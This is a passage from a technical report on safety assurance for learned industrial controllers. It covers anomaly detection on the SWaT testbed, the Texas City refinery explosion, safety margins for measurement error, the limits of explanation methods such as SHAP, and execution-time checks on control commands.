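When engineers lack a good model of the plant, they can use learned detectors, which rely instead on patterns fitted to past data. Researchers often test these detectors on SWaT, the testbed whose records trained BALLAST's digital twin. *ShaTS* (2025) describes SWaT as a small working plant with six linked processes and a data set of 946,722 sensor and actuator samples, recorded every second over 11 days.

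*WaXAI* (Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu, 2024) combined two detectors. Deep Support Vector Data Description (DeepSVDD) trains a neural network to place normal records close together and measures how far a new record lies from them. Empirical Cumulative distribution-based Outlier Detection (ECOD) calculates how rare each value is in the data and combines the results. Together they found all but one of the 41 attacks in the data set, according to Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*. ECOD found more attacks, while DeepSVDD raised fewer false alarms and caught some attacks that ECOD missed. The researchers recommended using both.

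Detecting 40 of 41 attacks is a good result, but the sample is small and comes from one plant. Even if these attacks were a random sample of future ones, the true miss rate could be as high as about 13%. The magazine's account also omits the false-alarm rate, and using both detectors produces at least as many false alarms as using either one alone.

A count of detected attacks means little without the number of false alarms and the delay before each detection. Attack records make up 5.77% of the data, or about 54,600 seconds, so the average attack lasts about 22 minutes. Suppose a detector gets credit for finding an attack if it flags any second of it. A detector that ignored the sensors and flagged 1% of all seconds at random would then find a ten-minute attack 99.8% of the time, but it would also raise about 8,900 false alarms in the 11 days, or 810 a day. Delay matters because, for a quench,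 an alarm in the twentieth minute of a fault may be useless.

The measured performance of anomaly detectors depends heavily on the choice of data. *A Radon-Nikodým Perspective on Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports scores for 13 detectors on six subsets of SWaT. On one subset, scores range from 0.07 to a perfect 1.00. The detector that scores lowest there reaches 0.82 on another subset, and several others score close to 0.5 on most subsets. A company could not safely use a detector's good score on one part of a testbed to predict how it would perform on another part, let alone on a chemical reactor.

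Combining learned detectors with physical laws looks more promising. In their 2026 review of related work, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues describe a detector that takes violations of conservation laws as inputs and reportedly tolerates errors of 15% in the hydraulic parameters. They also cite a study in a working energy system, where comparing network traffic with physical measurements sharply reduced false alarms. Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick told Communications of the ACM that machine-learned detection will inevitably replace model-based methods. The uneven SWaT scores are a reason to doubt that for irreversible actions. Checks based on conservation of mass or energy have an advantage there, because engineers know in advance which errors they can miss.

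Even an accurate detector of unusual data does not identify the cause. *GiBy* (Venugopalan and Adepu, 2025) counts attacks, faults and "unascertained states" all as anomalies. That is reasonable for alerting an operator, but a learned controller needs the cause to decide whether to disregard the thermometer or quench the batch.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower and overfilled it while their instruments showed the level falling. The resulting explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

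The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. When the liquid rose above that span, the transmitter could not measure the level but still showed a plausible value. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the displayed level with the actual level, which investigators calculated afterwards.

| Time | Level displayed | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
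| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

For about three hours, liquid entered the tower and almost none flowed out, because the operator had closed the outlet valve after misunderstanding where the product should go. He believed the falling level reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower heated up. A separate high-level alarm stayed silent, which he took as confirmation. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower, and the relief valves opened. A vapour cloud ignited six minutes later.

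The instruments looked consistent to the operator, but other readings contradicted them. The alarm that stayed silent should have sounded at 78% of the transmitter's range, and the transmitter read 97% when the startup resumed that morning, so one of the two had to be wrong. The operators could not notice the conflict because they did not know the alarm's set point.

The flow meter readings were also inconsistent with the transmitter's. At 10:10 a.m. they showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was wrong, since the true flow was probably zero, but even the displayed figures meant that the tower was gaining about 28,000 gallons an hour, enough to raise its level by roughly 30 feet an hour. A simple mass balance, like the one in BALLAST that allows a discrepancy of 0.35 m³ an hour in a water tank, would have exposed the false level reading hours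 before the explosion.

Texas City had a large residual, in state estimation terms, that nobody computed. The control system displayed the flows in and out on separate screens and did not calculate a balance. The CSB also found many causes that no calculation would have removed, including tired operators, understaffing and a faulty level transmitter whose repair supervisors had postponed until after the startup. Technicians had begun checking the critical alarms the day before, but a supervisor stopped them because there was no time.

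A learned controller might well have made the same mistake. In 15 of the unit's 19 startups over five years, including this one, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range. A controller trained on those records would have learned from level readings that were often meaningless, and would have treated a reading near the top of the scale as normal.

### Wider safety margins

A shield can allow for measurement errors that cannot be removed. If the true state lies within a distance ε of the estimate, the shield approves only actions that are safe in every state within that distance.

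The pressure shield described earlier had a margin of h = 8.5 − P and let each step use up a quarter of it. At an estimated 8.1 bar, the pressure may rise by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 bar. If the gauge can be wrong by 0.2 bar, the shield must calculate the margin from 8.3 bar instead, which allows a rise of only 0.05 bar. At an estimated 8.3 bar, it can allow no rise.

Possible measurement error lowers the temperature at which the predictive filter must open the quench valve. With perfect measurements, the filter could wait until 120 °C, and each degree of possible error lowers that threshold by one degree. At a lower threshold, the filter quenches more healthy batches. The table assumes, for illustration, that the peak temperatures of healthy batches are normally distributed with a mean of 105 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. For simplicity, it counts the true peaks that exceed each threshold.

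| Errors allowed for | Threshold | Healthy batches quenched per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 °C | 1 |
| Random error of the average of two thermometers (three standard deviations) | 117.9 °C | 5 |
| Random error and a shared bias of up to 2 °C | 115.9 °C | 15 |
| Random error and a shared bias of up to 6 °C | 111.9 °C | 84 |

Allowing for random error alone ruins few batches. Allowing for a shared bias of 6 °C as well ruins another 79 per 1,000. Since a timely quench reduces a loss of 50 units to 1, the wider margin reduces total losses only if it saves more than 1.6 vessels per 1,000 batches. The company would probably do better to spend on calibration, or on an instrument of a different kind, to justify the 2 °C allowance.

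The margin is also reliable only if ε is accurate. An estimator's own calculated uncertainty can be too small to use as ε, because the sensors may share a bias that the calculation leaves out. For independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the standard deviation of the average is 0.71 °C with two thermometers and 0.5 °C with four. If all four share a bias, the extra thermometers reduce the calculated uncertainty but not the bias, and the shield becomes less cautious without justification. Passing residual checks does not bound the bias either, so engineers have to get that part of ε from calibration records or independent instruments.

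A wider margin protects only against thermometers that read too low, which can lead to a missed quench. If the thermometers read 6 °C too high, a threshold of 111.9 °C opens the valve at a true temperature of 105.9 °C, which more than 40% of healthy batches reach. Because the quench, the filter's fallback, is itself irreversible, an error in either direction can cause a loss, and no margin protects against both.

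### A passed check and the five claims

How strongly a passed check supports claim 1, that the plant is in the reported state, depends on which faults are likely. Suppose that only one of the two thermometers is wrong by 6 °C in one check out of 1,000, and that both are wrong by that amount in one out of 10,000. Before the check, the probability of such an error is 0.11%. The check at the 5% limit catches 99% of the single faults, so a pass lowers the probability to about 0.011%. This tenfold reduction is valuable, but shared faults now make up about 90% of the remaining risk, and repeating the same check would barely reduce it.

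The check gives little support to the other claims. It does not compare the quench with its alternatives or show who authorised it. It supports claim 4 only at the time of the readings, because the plant's state can change before the valve opens.

It also does not support claim 2, the forecasts with and without the action. Suppose two batches are at a true temperature of 110 °C, and each has thermometers that read 110.0 and 110.2 °C. One batch is healthy and should continue. The other contains contaminated raw material, is a few minutes from a runaway, and may need a quench at once. J is 0.02 and the estimated temperature is correct for both. The state does not include the contamination, so no test of the temperature can distinguish the two batches.

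A Kalman filter comes closer to testing a forecast, since it compares a prediction with the outcome at every step. A long run of small errors is some evidence that the model describes normal operation ten seconds ahead. But the decision to quench depends on a forecast over minutes, under conditions where the model may never have been tested. It also depends on how the batch would respond to the cold liquid, and the small errors were all recorded with the valve shut.

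## Explanations produced after the decision

A check on the estimated state tests the readings that enter the learned controller, but not what the controller does with them. A person cannot learn why the quench valve opened by reading the thousands of fitted parameters in a neural network. Post-hoc explanation methods treat the trained controller as a function and measure how its output depends on each input.

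A toy controller makes four of these methods easy to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that a batch should be near 90 °C and 4 bar in its early stage, and that the controller computes a quench score from the temperature T and the pressure P:

score = 0.1(T − 90) + 0.5(P − 4)

The controller opens the valve when the score exceeds 0.5. With readings of 98 °C and 4.2 bar, the score is 0.9, so it opens the valve.

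### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides an output among the inputs. The division rule comes from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings among the players. The share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have baseline values. The second bracket is the change in output when input j switches from its baseline to its actual value. The first bracket weights each change so that φⱼ is the average change over every order in which the inputs could switch.

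With a baseline of 90 °C and 4 bar, the toy score starts at 0. Switching the temperature to its actual reading first raises the score to 0.8, and switching the pressure then adds 0.1. The other order gives the same shares, so the attributions are 0.8 for temperature and 0.1 for pressure. Order matters only when inputs interact. If the score also contained the term 0.5(T − 90)(P − 4), which equals 0.8 at these readings, all of that 0.8 would go to whichever input switched second. Averaging over the two orders would give each input half of it, for totals of 1.2 for temperature and 0.5 for pressure.

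The attributions depend on the baseline because SHAP explains only the difference from the baseline score. With a baseline of 97 °C, the temperature's share falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The calculation does not use the threshold for opening the valve, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 would keep the valve shut without changing the attributions.

Calculating the shares exactly requires the output for every subset of inputs. With 50 inputs, as in the cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, there are about 10¹⁵ subsets, so software estimates the shares from a sample of them.

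### Sensitivity, probing and surrogates

Gradient sensitivity measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. For a policy π and a state s, the sensitivity to input j is

gⱼ(s) = |∂π(s)/∂sⱼ|

Averaging the gradient over many states ranks the inputs. The toy score's gradient is 0.1 per degree and 0.5 per bar, so this method ranks pressure first, although temperature contributed eight times as much to the decision. Both results are correct, because SHAP divides the change that occurred among the inputs, while the gradient describes the effect of a further small change. The gradient also depends on the units (with pressure in kilopascals, it would be 0.005), so engineers put the inputs on a common scale before comparing their gradients.

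In probing, an engineer feeds the controller constructed inputs and records what it does. If the engineer holds the pressure at 4.2 bar and raises the temperature from 90 °C, the valve opens just above 94 °C. At 4 bar it opens just above 95 °C. A process engineer can compare these thresholds with studies of the reaction, which makes probing the easiest of the four methods to use in a safety argument. However, probing can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations, since ten values for each of 50 inputs would make 10⁵⁰ of them.

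A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the controller. It is usually a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with the single question "Is the temperature above 94 °C?" would match the toy controller in many states. At 93 °C and 4.6 bar, however, the controller opens the valve because the score is 0.6, while the tree leaves it shut because the temperature is below 94 °C. More questions would improve the match, but a high rate of agreement can still mislead when the important action is rare. If the controller opens the valve once in 1,000 decisions, a tree that never opens it agrees with the controller 99.9% of the time.

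### A correct account of a wrong reading

Suppose the true temperature is 92 °C and both thermometers share the fault described in the previous section. With correct readings, the score would have been 0.3 and the valve would have stayed shut. The attributions are still 0.8 and 0.1, because the controller calculated the score from a reading of 98 °C. The explanation is therefore wrong about the condition of the plant, even though it accurately describes the model's calculation.

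The other three methods have the same limitation because they examine the controller, not the vessel. The attribution can still help an operator choose what to check. Temperature accounts for eight ninths of the score, so an operator with time for only one check should check the thermometers.

### A compressed-air controller

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies three of the four methods to an industrial controller. The plant was the compressed-air supply of a tool factory, with one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors of 30 kW each and about 5 m³ of storage. The team recorded about two weeks of data at five-second intervals, used them to set up a simulator based on the ideal gas law, and trained the controller entirely in that simulator. The controller's inputs were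 the pressure, a forecast of air demand up to 25 seconds ahead, and the current level of each compressor.

The reward penalized electricity use, pressure above a reference value, and switching the fixed-speed compressor too often. The pressure and switching penalties replaced hard limits, so the controller could still exceed a limit. Bezold and colleagues then ran the controller on the factory's recorded demand. On one representative day, it kept the pressure under the system's 8 bar limit and used about 4% less energy than the factory's own controller because its average pressure was lower. They left tests over more days and on the real compressors to later work.

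The probing test held the pressure at five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, output rose with forecast demand. The rise was smooth in a version with one compressor but came in jumps with three, much as a conventional controller starts additional machines one at a time.

They computed gradients over 800 random states and SHAP values for 120 states, using another 1,024 random states as the SHAP baseline. Pressure was the most influential input in every version they tested, and the forecast for the next five seconds usually came second. The two methods disagreed in the version with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where SHAP ranked the level of one compressor above the forecast and gradients ranked it below. SHAP also showed that the fixed-speed compressor tended to lower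 the total output when it was off. The team found this counterintuitive and offered only a tentative explanation.

The compressor levels may rank low partly because the team computed SHAP values for the sum of all the compressors' outputs. An input that moved load from one machine to another without changing the total would receive an attribution of zero, even if it determined which machine started.

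Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP values for a controller that had completed only five rounds of training. Its most influential input was the level of one compressor, ahead of the pressure, which makes no physical sense. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. The result also suggests that an implausible ranking can expose a bad controller, although a plausible ranking is much weaker evidence that a controller is good. For example, if the toy controller opened the valve at a score of 5 instead of 0.5, temperature would still come first in its attributions, but the reactor would have no protection until about 139 °C.

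In their introduction, Bezold and colleagues call for more research on robustness "under rare and adversarial scenarios" before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical systems. Later they are less careful, and present their explanations of nine combinations of pressure and demand as support for deployment in safety-critical plants. The evidence fits the earlier caveat better, because their tests covered extreme values of pressure and demand but no faulty sensor, failed compressor or attack.

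### Which sensor caused the alarm

Explanations of control decisions are hard to score because nobody has an independent record of the true reason. Anomaly detectors allow a better test, because researchers who falsify a particular sensor or actuator value on a testbed know which component an explanation of the alarm should rank first.

In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) ran this test on 156 manipulations, 67 from attacks on two water testbeds and 89 from a simulated chemical process. Of the two earlier evaluations with numerical results, one used ten attacks and the other used two. Fung and colleagues began with the simplest method, which ranks components by the gap between the value the detector predicted and the value it received. The table gives the share of detected manipulations for which the right component ranked first, in the top five,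 or in the top ten.

| Detector | First | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model (statistical) | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD (statistical) | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| Gated recurrent network | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| Long short-term memory network | 24% | 55% | 66% |

SHAP and the other attribution methods did no better at the moment of the alarm, mainly because of the alarm's timing. In one attack on the water-treatment testbed, the alarm came more than 100 seconds after the researchers had falsified a chemical sensor. By then many other readings had drifted in response and also looked abnormal. A very early alarm was also hard to explain, because the 50 time steps of data behind it were mostly normal.

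Fung and colleagues then repeated the analysis with data that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA, an attribution method designed for security work, improved the most. With the convolutional network, the right component moved from an average of 25% of the way down LEMNA's list to 11%. Nobody knows the starting time during a real attack, so an operator who has to act on the alarm cannot get this improvement. All the attribution methods did worst on actuators that are either on or off, which would include many quench valves. A weighted combination of three methods outperformed each of them alone.

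Later results are mixed. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives a newer method's results for 36 attacks on the same water-treatment testbed. The method ranked every attacked component in its top three in 13 attacks, only some of them in nine, and none in the other 14.

*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) claims a much higher attribution accuracy, 94.3% compared with 67.8% for the best alternative. It also reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.837, which is the average score when each case scores 1 if the right component is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. A method that ranked the right component first 94.3% of the time would score at least 0.943. If both figures describe the same cases, the method did so in somewhere between 67% and 84% of them. That would still be a large improvement, but it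 needs independent confirmation. *ASTRO* (2026) claims that SHAP located an attack correctly and supports this with a plot of a single attack.

### Why a healthy sensor can look faulty

Explaining decisions afterwards is difficult partly because the readings in a plant depend on one another. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) describes SHAP and similar methods as impractical for large water systems because they score components one by one and miss interactions between sensors and actuators.

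In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) define the anomaly score v of a set of readings as the negative logarithm of its probability density in normal operation, so rare readings score high. They prove that when the readings are independent, a test based on a sensor's Shapley value gives the same results as a test that uses that sensor's own score and needs much less computation. When the readings are dependent, the two tests can give very different results.

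Suppose two thermometers normally rise and fall together with a correlation of ρ = 0.9, and measure each reading in standard deviations from its mean. The first thermometer is healthy and reads 0. The second is faulty and reads 6. Leaving out constants, the healthy thermometer's own score is 0, but its Shapley value is

φ₁ = ½ v(1) + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)] = 6²ρ² / 4(1 − ρ²) ≈ 38

The second bracket is large because the pair of readings is far less likely than the faulty reading by itself. The disagreement between the thermometers is the evidence of a fault, and the Shapley formula assigns part of that evidence to the healthy thermometer. φ₁ grows with the square of the error, so it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. This matches the simulations of Blum and colleagues, where the probability of wrongly flagging the healthy sensor approached one.

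The faulty thermometer's Shapley value is about 56, so it would still rank above the other thermometer. But an operator who sees both flagged might reasonably conclude that both are wrong, or that the batch really is in an abnormal state.

### What explanations do for operators

According to Communications of the ACM, Subhash Lakshminarayana regards the lack of explanations as a major barrier to using learned detectors in real systems, and expects explainable AI to support decisions in grid control rooms. Some practitioners also find explanations useful, provided they are unlikely to omit the component responsible. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate sample explanations from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of five suspect components scored 4.14 when the chance of omitting the responsible component was 10%, but only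 1.57 when that chance was 50%. A list of all 34 components, which could omit nothing, scored 2.43.

The methods' accuracy was closer to the bad end of this range. Fung and colleagues found that the highest error rates in the survey, where explanations scored between 1.3 and 2.1, roughly matched those of the simple ranking by prediction error. The middle error rates, where explanations scored between 2.0 and 3.1, matched those of their best combination of methods. Seven people are a very small sample, and their ratings measure opinion, not performance. Several of them complained that false alarms already send them on "wild goose chases", and an explanation that points to the wrong sensor could add to these.

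Experiments also suggest that explanations can make people less likely to catch a model's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes than people who could not, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. These tasks are very different from control-room work, and trained operators may behave differently. Even so, a company should not assume that an explanation on the screen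 will help an operator catch a wrong quench.

### Interpretable models instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not rely on black-box models for important decisions, even when the models come with explanations. She reasons that an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is therefore wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. She adds that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables, so developers should build a model that people can read in the first place.

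Plant readings are structured data with meaningful variables, and the toy quench score is the kind of model Rudin recommends. Its formula shows how it weighs temperature against pressure, so SHAP is unnecessary. However, much of her evidence concerns one-off predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A controller acts repeatedly on a process that responds to it, and a readable rule may be harder to find for that task. A readable rule also doesn't protect against false readings. The toy formula gives 0.9 at a reading of 98 °C whatever the true temperature is.

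One reply to Rudin is that explanations can reveal faults before deployment, when a partial or approximate account can still be useful. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A submarine reactor that loses a coolant pump may have to shut down, cutting off the vessel's main source of power. The researchers trained a controller to keep a simplified, simulated reactor running on natural circulation, in which temperature differences alone move the water. Eight heaters represented the reactor's output in two cooling loops. The reward was the number of heaters in use, minus a penalty when the temperature exceeded its limit.

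The controller had seven inputs: the tilt of the vessel and three successive temperatures from each loop. Montana and colleagues trained a decision tree on 6,000 records of its choices, using only the current temperature of each loop. A tree eleven questions deep agreed with up to 97% of the choices. It showed that the controller would turn on all the heaters if one loop became much hotter than the other. Ordinary test runs would not have exposed this behaviour, because the simulator's physics prevented such large temperature differences. The behaviour might matter a great deal if the real reactor differed from the simulator. Developers who see it in the tree can correct or retrain the controller.

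If a tree reproduces 97% of the choices, Rudin could ask why the team did not use a tree as the controller. Montana and colleagues say that this tree could not control the reactor because it ignores earlier temperatures and so does not account for how fast the water is heating up. A tree with all seven inputs might do better but would be harder to read. The 3% of choices on which the tree and the controller differ are also a problem if the company wants to treat the tree as a description of the controller, for the reason given above about rare actions.

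Explanations are also useful in incident inquiries. Investigators have time, and unlike operators, they can often establish when a fault began. Fung and colleagues found that attribution methods given the right starting time worked about as well on manipulations the detector had missed as on those it had caught. They suggest running the methods on stored plant data after an incident. At the accuracy LEMNA achieved in these tests, the right component in a plant with 50 components would rank fourth to sixth on average. That is accurate enough to shorten an investigation, since investigators can test each suspect instrument.

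Both uses are consistent with Rudin's main point, because engineers use the explanation to find things to verify by other means, and nobody relies on it to approve a particular action.

### Explaining the shield before the action

A company can also explain the shield without explaining the learned controller. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) observe that shields are often as hard to understand as the controllers they supervise, because many are tables that list the allowed actions for every state. One of their test cases, a car on a three-lane highway, needed a table with 232,216 entries.

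Their method uses the shield's own model of the environment to calculate, for every state and action, the lowest probability of a safety violation that the system can still achieve afterwards. An action is unsafe if this risk exceeds a threshold ε. That gives four kinds of state:

- In a *safe* state, every action has an acceptable risk.
- In a *critical* state, some actions do and others don't.
- In a *dangerous* state, no action does, but nothing has gone wrong yet. The shield allows only the action with the lowest risk.
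- In an *unsafe* state, the violation has already happened.

One decision tree shows which kind of state the system is in and why, and a second shows which actions the shield allows in that state. If an operator asks why the shield blocked an action, a third diagram traces what could follow from the action even if the system took the safest action at every later step. In one test, a robot crossed a frozen lake where each move had a 5% chance of going astray. The diagram for a blocked move showed paths into a hole with a combined probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075.

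The trees were small. In the three-lane case, the first had 57 nodes and the second averaged about 45, while a single tree for the whole shield had 555. The first tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it describes those categories exactly, which answers Rudin's objection for the shield.

In the quench example, suppose the batch is at 123 °C and the shield uses the same figures as the earlier predictive filter. The first tree would classify the state as critical. The diagram would show that if the valve stays shut, the batch could reach 133 °C by the next check and 138 °C before the quench takes effect, 3 °C above the highest temperature at which a quench works. An engineer can dispute each of these numbers before anyone opens the valve, which is impossible with a list of attributions.

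The method explains why the shield forbids an action, but not why the learned controller chose one of the actions that the shield allows. At 90 °C, for example, the shield allows both quenching and waiting, so the explanation shows only that the state counts as safe. Every error in the shield's model also carries over to the diagrams.

Rieder and colleagues tested their method on a grid, a simulated highway and a simulated taxiing aircraft, all with a finite list of states. These tests also differ from conditions in a plant. They measured how understandable the trees were by counting nodes, and left a study with human users to later work. Computing a tree on a laptop took about two seconds for the frozen-lake grid and up to 17 seconds for the highway. To use the trees in the reactor's last minute, the company would need to compute most of them in advance.

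### What explanation adds to the five claims

Explanations give no direct evidence for claim 1, that the plant is in the reported state, though they can show which reading most needs checking. They can also reveal gaps in the forecasts covered by claim 2. For example, if engineers know that old raw material is less stable, but probing shows that the controller's output never changes with the material's age, then the controller's forecast is missing something. If the output does change with age, the controller uses that variable but may use it incorrectly.

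An ordinary attribution provides no evidence about claim 3, because it divides up the score for quenching and does not compare quenching with waiting. If a controller was trained with a Q function, which estimates the return from each action, developers could instead apply SHAP to Q(quench) − Q(wait). This would show which readings led the controller to favor one action over the other, but the two estimates could still be wrong. Explanations provide no evidence about claim 4, which depends on what happens between the decision and the movement of the valve.

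Explanation contributes most to claim 5, provided that it comes early. A plant manager cannot meaningfully approve a neural network's parameters, but can approve a statement such as "the valve opens above 94 °C at 4.2 bar" if engineers have probed the controller thoroughly enough to support it. An explanation produced after a quench may help to establish who should answer for it, but cannot substitute for prior approval.

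An explanation can be much less useful a minute later, once the controller has acted. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the controller's proposed quenches result from a faulty thermometer and the rest are responses to real runaways. An attribution prompts a check of the thermometers, which catches 80% of the faults. A check before the valve opens prevents an unnecessary quench in 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of cases, but a check afterwards is too late to save that batch.

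However, waiting for the check can make the quench fail. If this happens in a share q of the real runaways, the added loss is 0.75 × 50q, or 37.5q, which exceeds the saving once q is above about 0.5%. An explanation and a check are probably worth waiting for when several minutes remain, but probably not in the last minute. The explanation can then help only with later batches, for example by leading a technician to a faulty thermometer before the next batch starts.

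## Operator approval and the check at the moment of action

Even when nobody waits for an explanation, time passes between the learned controller's decision and the valve moving. The controller has to finish its calculation, the command may wait in a queue or for an operator's confirmation, and a network has to carry it to the equipment. The batch keeps changing during this delay, so a command can be right when the controller proposes it and wrong when it takes effect, which is the failure that claim 4 has to rule out.

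### From decision to effect

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the execution gap. In its main example, a planner built on a language model generates a command to restart a conveyor at an assembly station. Generating the command takes about a second, and the command may then wait for confirmation. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed when it arrives, but it would start the conveyor while the line is paused.

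Their remedy is to attach the decision's assumptions and expiry time to the command. A program called XAIR then checks them against a stored copy of the plant's state:

1. The planner decides to restart the conveyor. It records the time, how long the decision stays valid and what it assumes, for example that the line is running and the gripper is open.
2. XAIR compares these assumptions with the copy.
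3. A gateway repeats the comparison just before it releases the command.
4. The command travels to the controller that runs the conveyor.
5. The controller acts on it in its next scan, the cycle in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Here a scan took place every 10 milliseconds.

The weakness is in step 3. The controller holds the authoritative record of the line's state, so a pause takes effect there first and reaches the copy slightly later. If the pause reaches the copy before the gateway's check, the gateway blocks the command. If the pause comes after step 5, it stops a conveyor that was started correctly. But if the pause takes effect before step 5 and reaches the copy only after the check, the copy still shows a running line when the gateway checks it, and the gateway lets the command through.

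### A check inside the controller

D'Agati and colleagues used six testbed configurations: a single server, a server with reserved processor cores, containers on a simulated network, two machines on a wide-area link, two on a local wireless network, and small embedded boards. They ran the controller experiment on four of these and on OpenPLC, a software PLC, and paused the line up to 200 milliseconds after submitting each command.

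On the container network, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6–16 milliseconds after submission. It also missed at least half of those made at 20–40 milliseconds on the wireless network, and from 160 milliseconds up to the longest delay tested on the wide-area link.

The team also tested two checks inside the controller. The first, an interlock, executes the command only if the line is running during the same scan. The second, a version comparison, uses a counter that increases whenever the line's state changes. The command carries the count from the earlier check, and the controller rejects the command if the count has changed. The table gives the results on the container network when the gateway made the check in step 3.

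| Check in the controller | Line paused: command ran during the pause | Line paused and resumed: command ran during the pause | Line paused and resumed: command ran after the resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version comparison | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

Both checks closed the gap because the controller ran them in the same scan as the action, so the line's state could not change in between. Only the version comparison caught a pause that an operator had already undone. Suppose the counter stands at 41 when the gateway checks. The pause raises it to 42 and the resume to 43, so the controller refuses a command with an expected value of 41. The interlock checks only whether the line is running, so it would allow the command. Whether an undone pause should cancel a command is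 a policy decision, but cancelling can be justified because someone may have opened a guard door or moved a part in the meantime.

D'Agati and colleagues point out that the zeros follow from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The share of commands that went through without a controller check depends on when the team chose to pause the line, so the length of the unprotected interval is a more useful finding. All the controllers were software without physical inputs or outputs, and a trial on plant hardware is still to come.

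A version comparison can also reject valid commands if its counter rises with changes that don't affect whether the command is valid. When the counter also tracked three fast-changing variables that the command did not use, 37–100% of valid commands never ran. When it tracked only the line's state, the controller rejected none of 800 commands. In a separate test at the gateway, commands required a pressure to stay below a threshold. The pressure never crossed the threshold, but a counter that rose with every change in pressure blocked 37% of the commands. A counter that rose only when the condition became true or false blocked none.

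The batch temperature changes at almost every reading. If readings arrive every ten seconds and an operator takes 30 seconds to confirm, a counter tied to the temperature would block nearly every quench. The counter should instead be tied to a condition such as "the temperature is above 110 °C".

D'Agati and colleagues state that their results do not certify safety. XAIR checks only the assumptions that someone has declared. When the planner left out the condition about the line, XAIR released the command after every pause, until an operator policy made the condition mandatory. A quench command with no declared assumption about the raw material would likewise pass every check, even if the batch were contaminated. The controller can guarantee only the state it owns. If another controller reads the pressure gauge, the first controller again has only a copy of the pressure, and the gap remains.

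### When the check fails

XAIR refuses a command if an assumption no longer holds or if it cannot reach the stored copy. This default is sensible for restarting a conveyor but dangerous for stopping one, so XAIR lets ordinary stop commands through without these checks. Emergency stops bypass XAIR altogether. A stop also cancels earlier commands to the same machine. Without this rule, XAIR's gateway released 238 of 330 restart commands after a stop, compared with none with it.

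The quench fits neither category because it stops a dangerous reaction but also ruins the batch. Refusing it because a database is offline could burst the vessel, and exempting it from checks could destroy a batch that recovered while the command was waiting. The company has to choose a default in advance, and the best choice depends on the time left. With several minutes left, the system can withhold the command and call an operator. In the last minute, opening the valve is the better choice under the earlier comparison of losses if the chance of a runaway is above 0.02.

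*A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026) also proposes that the last software component before the output perform a fresh check. The paper is an individual's Internet-Draft from August 2026, which is a work in progress and not a standard.

### The operator's time budget

Waiting for an operator usually adds far more delay than a network does. D'Agati and colleagues used a factory's production log to estimate the effect of long waits. For decisions made at random moments while a machine was idle, the machine's state changed within a minute in 0.13% of cases and within an hour in 5.4%. For decisions made as soon as a machine became idle, the figures were 14% and 43%. These rates would not transfer to a reactor, but they show that a decision can go out of date while it waits for approval.

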